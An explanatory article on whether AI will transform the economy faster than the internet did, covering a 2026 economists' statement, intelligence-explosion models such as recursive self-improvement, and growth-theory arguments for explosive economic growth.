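# Will AI change the economy faster than the internet did?

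## What "faster than the internet" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) now usually means computer systems that learn from large amounts of text, images and code and can write, program, translate and answer questions. OpenAI released the best known of these systems, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Economists and AI researchers have since argued about how quickly such systems will change the economy, mostly by comparing them with earlier technologies. Steam engines, electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to change how people work and how much they produce, but many AI researchers and some economists expect AI to do so within years.

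On 13 July 2026 a group of economists put that expectation into a public statement, "We Must Act Now". It says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". It lists large-scale job displacement among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities. The signatories call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build the institutions that would "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

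The organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. *We Must Act Now* (2026), the release from Brynjolfsson's centre, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, reports more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates. A Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026), reports fifteen laureates. Two days later the number of signatories was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

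The signatories include Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke, as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Some signatories work for the companies that build the technology. PYMNTS's *Tech Leaders and Economists Call for AI Guardrails to Protect Workers* counts ten people with ties to the AI company Anthropic and six with ties to OpenAI, though Silicon Canals stresses that they signed as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. Korinek, one of the ten, is on leave from his university to head Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, according to *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026).

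Some signatories had spent years doubting that AI would do anything of the kind. The best known is Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson, another signatory. By his own account, which the economics writer Noah Smith quotes in Noahpinion's *Why I didn't sign the "We Must Act Now" statement (yet)*, Acemoglu refused to sign the first version and helped revise it. He agreed most with the ending, about steering AI to complement people, which he has advocated for more than a decade. Three weeks earlier, as Fortune (2026) reported, he had argued that very large productivity gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work), and he doubted that it was near. According to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see where AI is taking the economy*,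 he still doubts that AI will move as fast as its boosters claim, although recent advances have worried him.

The critics objected more to the call to act than to the forecast. In a post that Axios quotes, John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution granted that AI "might have big effects" but objected to policymakers steering a technology before they understand it. He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. Smith did not want to endorse policies that the organisers had not yet specified. He also thinks steering is impossible, because inventors cannot know whether their inventions will replace workers or help them.

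The list of signatories is weak evidence about speed because the statement uses "may" and "could" without giving probabilities. An economist who gives the transformation one chance in twenty could sign it alongside one who thinks it nearly certain. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, read the statement as an admission that economists don't know what is coming, and Cunningham expressed similar uncertainty in the release: "We are driving in the fog."

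### Four speeds

The statement goes from more powerful AI to a transformed economy in two sentences, but quite a lot has to happen in between. Korinek doesn't separate these steps when he says that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but that AI "may give us only a few years". He could mean a few years until any of at least four outcomes, each of which is measured differently.

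One meaning is how quickly AI itself improves. METR tracks this with a time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Neither measure depends on whether people use the system.

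Take-up is a separate matter, and it has two parts that surveys often fail to distinguish. Adoption is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all. Intensity of use is how much they use it, for example in hours of work or share of tasks. If every adult in a country asked a chatbot one question a month, adoption would be complete but intensity would be close to zero. Economic historians also use the term adoption lag for the time between a technology's invention and its use in a given country or industry.

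Another measure is output per hour of work, which is what most economists mean when they ask whether a technology has "changed the economy". A firm can buy AI for all its staff and produce no more per hour than before.

The pace at which workers lose their jobs to AI is the hardest of the four to measure. Researchers often use "exposure" instead, meaning that a job contains tasks AI could do, but a worker can be exposed for years without losing the job. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that one worker in four has an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, and it expected most of those jobs to change rather than disappear, according to Silicon Canals. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, points out that economists measure exposure in five different ways, which disagree most where the stakes are highest, The Next Web reports. Even when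 AI can do a job's tasks, it doesn't always replace the worker. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, predicted the end of human radiologists within a few years, but their hiring and pay went up instead, as Smith recalls in Noahpinion.

With the internet, the four speeds differed widely. The technology improved very quickly. The backbone network that the US National Science Foundation ran for universities carried 56,000 bits a second in 1986 and 45 million by 1992, about 800 times as much. People also took up the internet quickly once there was enough online to interest them. Pew Research Center surveys found 14 per cent of American adults online in 1995 and about half in 2000. The effect on output per hour was much less impressive. American productivity growth rose for about a decade from 1995 and then fell back. Job losses came late and unevenly. Newspapers lost much of their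 advertising to websites, but by Pew's count American papers still had about 71,000 newsroom employees in 2008. By 2020 they had about 31,000, partly because of the 2008 recession.

AI could therefore spread faster than the internet without raising productivity faster. The comparison also depends on the starting date chosen for each technology. Engineers sent the first message over ARPANET, the internet's military-funded ancestor, in 1969, and the World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991. The internet reached half of American adults 31 years after that first message, but only nine years after the Web opened. AI's starting date could likewise be the 1950s, when researchers named the field, or 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Counting one technology from its laboratory origins and the other from its product launch makes the second look faster.

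### Productivity and growth

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If a country's output grows by 3 per cent in a year and its hours of work by 1 per cent, labour productivity has grown by about 2 per cent. Part of that gain may come from more equipment, because a worker with a digger moves more earth than a worker with a shovel. Economists therefore also calculate growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain.

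The usual method goes back to a 1957 paper by Robert Solow. It weights the growth of each input by that input's share of national income and subtracts the result from the growth of output:

total factor productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × growth in hours)

Suppose that in the same country the stock of machines and buildings grew by 4 per cent, and that capital earns a third of income and labour two thirds. Capital then accounts for 4/3 of a percentage point of growth and labour for 2/3, which together make up 2 of the 3 points. The remaining point is total factor productivity growth. Because it is calculated as a residual, it includes any errors in the other figures.

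The difference between the two measures is important for AI because companies are spending heavily on chips and data centres. This spending adds to capital, so it can raise output per hour before anyone finds a better way of working. A good year for labour productivity therefore does not by itself prove that AI has made work more efficient.

Economists call steam, electricity and computers general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the idea its standard form in a 1995 paper. These technologies are used across most of the economy, keep improving, and lead to further inventions in the industries that use them. Putting an electric motor in a factory built around a steam engine brings a modest improvement, and redesigning the factory brings a larger one. Much of the argument over AI is about how long businesses will take to redesign their work around it, and whether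 AI could do some of the redesigning.

People on all sides also call growth "exponential" when they mean merely "fast". The table follows three quantities that all start at 100.

| Year | Linear: adds 10 a year | Exponential: doubles every 10 years | Faster than exponential: each doubling takes half as long as the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 15 | 250 | 283 | 400 |
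| 17.5 | 275 | 336 | 800 |
| 18.75 | 288 | 367 | 1,600 |
| 20 | 300 | 400 | no finite value |

All three start at 100 and reach 200 in year 10, so those two figures alone can't distinguish them, but their growth rates differ. Linear growth adds 10 a year, so its rate falls from 10 per cent at the start to 5 per cent when the quantity reaches 200. Exponential growth keeps a constant rate, here about 7 per cent a year. In the right-hand column, the rate rises with the level, from 5 per cent a year at the start to 10 per cent at 200 and 20 per cent at 400.

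Exponential growth follows dx/dt = gx, where x is the quantity, t is the time in years and g is a constant. The right-hand column follows dx/dt = x²/2000, whose solution is x = 2000/(20 − t). The denominator reaches zero in year 20, so x grows without limit as that date approaches. This happens at some finite date for any power of x above 1, but not for a power of exactly 1.

Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year for more than a century, which doubles it about every 35 years. Economists who write about AI use "explosive growth" to mean output growth of at least ten times the recent rate, roughly 20 to 30 per cent a year or higher. An economy doubles in about four years at 20 per cent, and in about two and a half at 30 per cent. Even an economy that grew by a steady 30 per cent a year would still be growing exponentially, and would never reach the bottom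 right-hand corner of the table.

### The word "singularity"

Mathematicians call a point like year 20 a singularity because the formula stops giving a finite answer there. In real life, it usually means the formula has stopped applying. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to the history of world population in a paper in the journal Science. Their curve went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade.

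The popular use of "singularity" has a different origin. After the mathematician John von Neumann died in 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute recalling a conversation they had about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to them to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. Ulam's sentence is the only record of von Neumann's idea.

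Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the word "singularity" to AI. In a 1993 essay, "The Coming Technological Singularity", he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He drew on the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design still better ones. Vinge's singularity is mainly a limit on foresight, because he thought human models of the future would no longer hold once there were minds greater than human ones.

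Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, popularized the term "singularity" with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, in which he predicted that it would arrive in 2045. He bases this prediction on exponential trends in computing. He concedes that growth rates would stay mathematically finite, and uses the word to mean change so fast that it looks like a break to the people living through it. By 2025 the word had become loose enough that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, titled an essay "The Gentle Singularity".

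The narrower term "intelligence explosion" avoids some of this confusion. It means AI speeding up AI progress enough to compress years of advances into months or less. The definition doesn't require any quantity to become infinite or specify the effect on output or jobs.

### Three positions

Some researchers expect AI to take over so much of its own development that AI progress and economic growth both explode. Others expect AI to advance very fast but the economy to follow slowly, because AI cannot yet do some tasks and firms and institutions need time to change. A third group sees AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and expects it to spread through the economy over decades as they did.

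## The case that AI will speed up its own development

People who expect both AI progress and economic growth to explode start from the argument that Vinge took from I. J. Good. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building one early.

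Good explained how a chain of ever better machines could continue, but not why it would speed up. Suppose each machine designs 10 per cent faster than its predecessor, but the next machine is always twice as hard to design. Each step then takes almost twice as long as the one before, so the machines keep improving without an explosion. Later researchers have therefore tried to compare how fast AI adds to research with how fast research gets harder.

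Good's argument required a machine that could beat people at everything, but the current argument requires only AI that can do AI research well. AI's contribution to making better AI is usually called recursive self-improvement. The term covers both the early stages, in which people still do most of the work, and a process that runs without them.

### Millions of automated researchers

In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues restated the argument with numbers in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (R&D is research and development). The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη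 νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Their employers gain when investors believe that AI is about to become far more powerful. But the authors also want governments to consider placing auditors inside those companies and limiting how fast automated research can scale up.

The argument is that as AI systems get better at AI research, they add to the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems, and the cycle repeats. Finding and training another human researcher takes years, but once a company has an AI system that does the same work, it can run as many copies as its chips allow.

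Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. It can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they treat as one researcher's working day, and dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the few thousand people who now do this work at the leading companies.

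The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems, and that all of OpenAI's capacity for running AI, much of which now serves customers, would go to research. But even a tenth of the central estimate is 2 million, so humans would still do only a small share of the work. It is harder to estimate how much faster research would go with so many researchers. Chan and colleagues consider the reverse case and argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if the companies had a tenth as many researchers, or if their researchers worked a tenth as fast.

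### Software, chip designs and chip factories

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and code that go into the next AI system. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the design and research work at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, and new AI systems run on the better chips that result. In the chip production loop, robots build and operate the chip factories, and even mine the raw materials, so that there are more chips for running AI and designing better robots.

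The loops differ in speed. The table gives the authors' figures, which they describe as very rough. "Room to improve" is how far each loop could raise effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software) before it reaches physical limits.

| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that the loop accelerates on its own | Room to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new AI system: about 3 months | 50% | 1 trillion times |
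| Chip technology | Refitting factories and printing new chips: many months | 65% | 1 million times |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | 80% | 100,000 times, using energy captured on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues expect companies to automate software research first, because it happens entirely on computers and AI companies can record their own employees' work to use for training. Chip design offers less training data, because designers often learn their skills through apprenticeship at firms that do not build AI. Automating factories requires capable robots, and robotics has been one of the slower fields of AI.

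The software loop is the fastest but also the least certain to accelerate, because research may run out of good ideas faster than AI can supply new researchers. Robots that can build everything needed to make more robots could accelerate more easily, because doubling their number doubles how many more they can build, as long as materials hold out. The authors put the odds of acceleration at 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and 90 per cent for all three loops combined. All these odds leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

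If the software loop fails, an intelligence explosion could still happen, but more slowly. In one of the paper's scenarios, AI progress starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and speeds up only as new factories open. In another, software quickly improves by a factor of about a thousand, then stalls until more hardware is available. A software intelligence explosion, which uses a fixed stock of chips, could take place inside a few companies before anyone else had changed how they work, whereas one that depends on robots building factories would itself be an industrial boom.

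The estimate that software could become a trillion times more efficient is the least certain figure in the table. It is based partly on the assumption that the first AI to match top human experts will need about 100,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in learning. Matching the brain's efficiency accounts for five of the twelve factors of ten. The other seven are a guess at how far software could surpass the brain.

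### The standard model

Most attempts to work out whether the software loop accelerates use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth. In the form that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives, it is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the amount of research labour, δ is a constant, and dA/dt is how much A rises per unit of time.

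The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ = 0.5, because some researchers chase the same ideas or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ / A^β, which falls as A rises if L stays the same. At β = 1, it halves every time A doubles. In Jones's theory, technology has nevertheless kept growing exponentially because the number of researchers has grown too.

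AI changes the equation by supplying the labour. Let A measure efficiency, meaning how much research work AI does per unit of computing power, and let C be the stock of chips. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. So L = C × A, and substituting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

The new exponent, p, is 1 + λ − β, so the growth rate of A is now proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, even without new chips or any human researchers. If λ equals β, A grows exponentially. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls as A rises, even though AI does all the research.

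Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling effort doubles efficiency twice, and the same chips can then run four times as many automated researchers, so the next doubling of effort takes less time. If r is 0.5, doubling effort enlarges the workforce by only 41 per cent, so the next doubling takes longer.

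Progress accelerates when r is above 1, which happens exactly when p is above 1. The two numbers generally differ unless both equal 1. For example, if λ = 0.8 and β = 0.4, r is 2 but p is 1.4. They can be confused because Ord uses r for the exponent p, whereas Chan and colleagues use r for the ratio λ/β.

Suppose A first doubles 12 months after AI has taken over all the research. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. This factor is 0.71 at p = 1.5, 1 at p = 1, and 1.41 at p = 0.5. The table gives the months needed to reach each level.

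| Level of A | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the start | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 times | 29 | 24 | 20 |
| 8 times | 53 | 36 | 26 |
| 32 times | 135 | 60 | 34 |
| 1,024 times | 898 | 120 | 40 |

A thousandfold improvement takes about 75 years at p = 0.5, ten years at p = 1, and less than three and a half years at p = 1.5. At p = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the total time never exceeds 12/(1 − 0.71), or about 41 months, however many doublings there are. The formula therefore predicts infinite improvement little more than a month after the thousandfold improvement.

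These figures leave out the initial jump in the workforce, when millions of automated researchers join a few thousand people. If λ were 0.5, a workforce a thousand times larger would make progress about 32 times as fast. That could produce decades of progress in a year even with r below 1, although the pace would then decline. Davidson and colleagues would also call this an intelligence explosion, since they use the term for any feedback loop that makes AI progress very fast.

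The substitution L = C × A also makes AI more plentiful without making it more capable, so Ord says the model really describes a "labour explosion". Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that under this model enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, which seems implausible. If great researchers are irreplaceable, a million mediocre AI systems would achieve less than the model predicts, but AI systems that improved in quality as well as number could achieve more.

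### Explosive growth without infinity

Ord makes two corrections to the standard model. First, he shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. The standard model excludes this possibility because it uses a fixed power of A. If dA/dt = A log A, the growth rate is log A. This rate keeps rising, so growth is always faster than exponential, but it rises too slowly for A ever to reach infinity. A squares at regular intervals, so if it goes from 10 to 100 in one period, it reaches 10,000 in the next and 100 million in the one after that.

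Progress might follow this formula if each automated researcher became slightly more productive as their number grew, for instance by building on one another's results. Ray Kurzweil preferred the formula because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord regards it as a narrow case, because slightly more duplicated effort or slightly harder ideas would stop growth from following it.

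AI systems improve in rounds, because people or AI must design each system, train it and put it to work before it can contribute to its successor. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. The standard model instead treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next.

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, worked out what would happen if each round of improvement took less time than the last. Suppose computers double in speed every two years and AI takes over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the automated researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. In this scenario, infinitely many doublings take a total of four years.

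Suppose instead that each round must take at least some minimum time, say a week. Only a finite number of rounds then fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A cannot reach infinity however large the gains become. A minimum time also slows growth considerably at much lower levels of A. In the example with p = 1.5, the continuous formula diverges after 41 months. If improvements arrive in three-month rounds, each adding three months of growth at the rate the formula gives for the start of the round, A is only about 40 times its starting level after 42 months. It is still accelerating, and six months later it is nearly 180 times its starting level.

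A singularity also requires generation times to shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. Generations of one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on shrink toward zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If the sum is finite, the gain per generation hardly matters, and adding the same fixed amount each time is enough to produce a singularity.

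Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that an explosion would go through phases. AI progress would start at the exponential pace that human researchers can sustain. As AI took over, generation times would shrink and the growth rate would climb. Once generation times could not shrink any further, progress would settle into a new, much faster exponential, and later level off as AI approached some ceiling, such as the limits of its hardware or training data.

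Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, so his corrections mainly change how to read the warning signs. If some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, this would point to a coming singularity under the standard model, but the same figures also fit a curve that never reaches one. Because growth rates measured over a short period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

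### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use the standard model for a more limited projection of how long AI progress would take to become ten times faster after full automation. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI, which give r = 1.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before.

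The calculation starts with a doubling that takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to halve the computing power needed to train a system of given ability. Each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, so the growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. Rounded up to nine, the doublings take about 17 months in total. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

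The projection holds only if AI does all AI research, r stays constant, and neither chips nor data becomes a limit. It also requires the effective number of researchers to rise in proportion to A, an assumption the paper concedes is questionable. Existing estimates of r measure how efficiently companies train AI, but the number of copies depends on how efficiently they run it, and nobody knows whether the two have similar returns.

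The projection is cautious in one respect, because it starts at today's pace and leaves out any initial jump from the millions of new researchers. But its value for λ, 1.40, is odd. It implies that doubling the researchers would multiply progress by 2.6, whereas Ord and Tadepalli both limit λ to at most 1 because extra researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Lowering λ to 1 and leaving β alone would put r just below 1, and progress would not accelerate. Lowering λ to 1 and reducing β to keep r at 1.39 would stretch the 17 months to about 23. The projection is therefore best read as an illustration of what would happen if r were well above 1. The estimates of r are uncertain enough to include values below 1.

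### What could slow it down

Chan and colleagues discuss five frictions. The model already includes diminishing returns, as β and λ, but holds them constant. In reality, r must eventually fall below 1 because AI will run into physical limits, and it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then.

Computing power is a separate problem, because researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run automated researchers. Suppose a company has enough chips for ten large experiments a month. If an experiment is informative only when it is nearly as large as the company's biggest training run, more efficient software doesn't help much. Each experiment needs less computing power, but the company can also train a more powerful system on the same chips, and the experiments have to grow to match. Even with a million automated researchers, the company could run only ten large experiments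 a month. If experiments do have to be that large, the authors say, the limited data imply that a software intelligence explosion is impossible. If small experiments can predict what will work at large scale, as they already do in some cases, computing power limits progress less.

Training data may run short as well. AI systems have learned mostly from text on the internet, which is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. People may also have little to teach a system that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, companies get around this by letting systems try problems and learn from whether they succeed. Much of AI research might work the same way, since an AI system can change some code and quickly test whether the change helped. Feedback in biology is slower and noisier. AI could therefore become superhuman at AI research while improving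 much less at other work.

Tadepalli replaces the assumption of full automation with a model in which AI can do a growing share of research tasks and people do the rest. If the tasks depend on one another, the work left to people limits total output. With the value Tadepalli uses for how easily one task can substitute for another, automating half of all tasks could raise research output to at most about six times the human level, even with unlimited computing power. The limit rises to about 370 times the human level when 90 per cent of tasks are automated, and to more than 100,000 times at 99 per cent.

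In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI to take over tasks quickly and also become more efficient quickly, and fast progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other. Automating a larger share of tasks is not enough by itself, because a fixed stock of chips then has to cover more tasks. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of the simulations.

Some steps are also slow. Training a leading AI system can take three months or more. At ten times today's pace, efficiency would double about every two weeks, so each three-month training run would have to deliver roughly a hundredfold gain to keep up. Companies could reduce the wait by repeatedly improving a finished system instead of training a new one from scratch, and more efficient methods would shorten training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either approach can help. Even if training time limits the acceleration,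 AI progress could settle at a constant pace far above today's. Ord points out that a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-paced progress every year.

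## The case that AI will multiply economic growth

AI raises output only when people or machines use it to produce more goods and services, however fast the technology improves. Some people at AI companies and a few economists expect this to happen on a scale that would make whole economies grow by 10 to 30 per cent a year or more.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal at Davos in January 2026 that growth of 5 to 10 per cent might come together with 10 per cent unemployment, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth*. Early that year he also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "we may get 10-20% per year growth in the economy", but not 300 per cent. He was explaining why the industry's computing power, which roughly triples every year, cannot keep outgrowing the economy that pays for it. He also worried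 that growth might reach 50 per cent in Silicon Valley and barely speed up elsewhere. He traced the 10 to 20 per cent to his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", although the 20 per cent in that essay was a "dream scenario" for developing countries.

OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* gives Amodei's growth forecast as 10 to 15 per cent and quotes two bolder ones. It is a brief on an essay that rejects such forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" that the coming decade "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". He granted that robotics might take longer and that regulation might slow adoption in medicine and law. But he expected automated researchers to "compress a decade of further algorithmic progress into a year or less" (quoted in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025)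 and then to solve the remaining obstacles to automating everything else.

The third claim comes from Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic. In a post that had spread widely by September 2026, he advised "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s", and Elon Musk endorsed it. OODA Loop interprets this as 100 per cent growth a year, but the wording also fits much slower growth, since an economy growing by only 15 per cent a year would double twice during the 2030s.

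| Growth a year | Time to double | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 10% | 7 years | 2.6 |
| 15% | 5 years | 4 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

Most of Amodei's usual range therefore falls short of explosive growth, but Aschenbrenner's figure meets the strictest definition of it. Amodei and Douglas have a commercial interest in forecasting high growth.

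Most economists forecast much smaller effects. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points. The other two are 18 points, from a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30 points, from a model by Epoch AI. In these two models, AI eventually does all or nearly all of the work, whereas most of the lower estimates assume that it makes a limited share of tasks cheaper.

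### Machines in place of workers

A country can save part of its income and build more machines, but it cannot build more workers in the same way. A bakery that buys a second oven for its only baker gets some extra bread, and a tenth oven adds almost nothing. Economists often describe a whole economy with the formula

output = technology × capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 per cent. Machines also wear out, and the cost of replacing them rises in proportion to their number. Eventually a country's savings cover only replacements, and capital stops growing. After that, output per person grows only if technology improves.

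If machines can do everything that workers do, an extra machine is also an extra worker. Doubling the machines then doubles output, and the gains from investment no longer shrink. Each year the country adds its savings to the capital stock and loses some capital to wear. Dividing both amounts by the existing stock gives its growth rate, and output grows at the same rate:

growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

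Suppose the country saves a quarter of its output, its capital is worth three years of output, and 5 per cent of the capital wears out each year. These are ordinary values for a rich country today. Growth is then 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 3.3 per cent a year, which is about as fast as the world economy already grows. Full automation by itself might therefore not speed up growth, although saving alone could then sustain that growth without any new technology.

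If capital instead produces its own value in a single year, output per unit of capital is 1 and growth is 0.25 × 1 − 0.05, or 20 per cent. Saving more would raise growth further, and high returns might persuade people to do so.

| Saving rate | Capital repays itself in 3 years | In 2 years | In 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.3% | 7.5% | 20% |
| 50% | 11.7% | 20% | 45% |

How quickly capital could pay for itself depends partly on what it consists of. Much of today's capital is houses, roads and offices, which last for decades and do not help to make more capital. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast an automated economy could copy itself. If production concentrated on the industries that matter most for making more machines, the economy could double in about a year, even without any technical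 improvement beyond full automation. This is an upper limit on growth, and an economy that also built homes and hospitals would grow more slowly.

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* starts from the cost of computing instead. If an AI worker needed about as much computation as a human brain performs, people would spend much of any extra income on more digital workers even at today's prices, and the effective workforce would grow by more than 10 per cent a year. Epoch stresses that nobody knows how much computation a good substitute for a worker would need.

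Estimates based on current wages can also make AI workers look too profitable. Suppose the chips and power for one AI worker cost $50,000, and the worker does a job that now pays $50,000 a year. The first such worker would repay its cost in a year, but the hundred-millionth would earn less because it would compete with all the others. In Korinek and Suh's model, as Cunningham summarises it, wages fall by about 85 per cent once automation passes a certain point. At that wage, an AI worker would take nearly seven years to repay its cost, unless AI workers also became cheaper.

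Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, nevertheless conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically. The formula gives that result only if output per unit of capital is well above one third or rises over time, as it would with better technology. Steady improvement in technology produces steady growth today, but in a fully automated economy it would accelerate growth, because each generation of machines would be better at making the next. Growth would take 110 years to rise from 3.3 to 20 per cent if technology improved by 1 per cent a year, but less than 12 years if it improved by 10 per cent a year. The larger forecasts therefore depend on AI doing research as well as production.

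### Automating research in every industry

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones first circulated in 2017, added these two kinds of automation to standard growth theory. If machines make all the goods while technology improves at a constant rate, the growth rate rises forever but output remains finite at every date. If machines also produce the ideas, output can become infinite in finite time, a mathematical singularity, under the same kind of condition as in the standard model of AI research.

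Nine years later Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Korinek connected AI research to the rest of the economy in NBER Working Paper 35155, "When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?" (2026). Korinek did this work before he joined Anthropic. Their model includes the loops through AI software and chip research, and adds two through the wider economy. In one, AI workers help produce goods, and the income from those goods pays for more chips, which run more AI workers. In the other, AI workers do research that improves technology in general.

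Growth explodes if the loops together have increasing returns. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that each dollar spent on running AI must eventually bring back more than a dollar of output. Whether it does depends on labour's share of income, how quickly research in each field gets harder, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. Using past data to estimate the first two, they find that AI needs to do only 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector for growth to explode.

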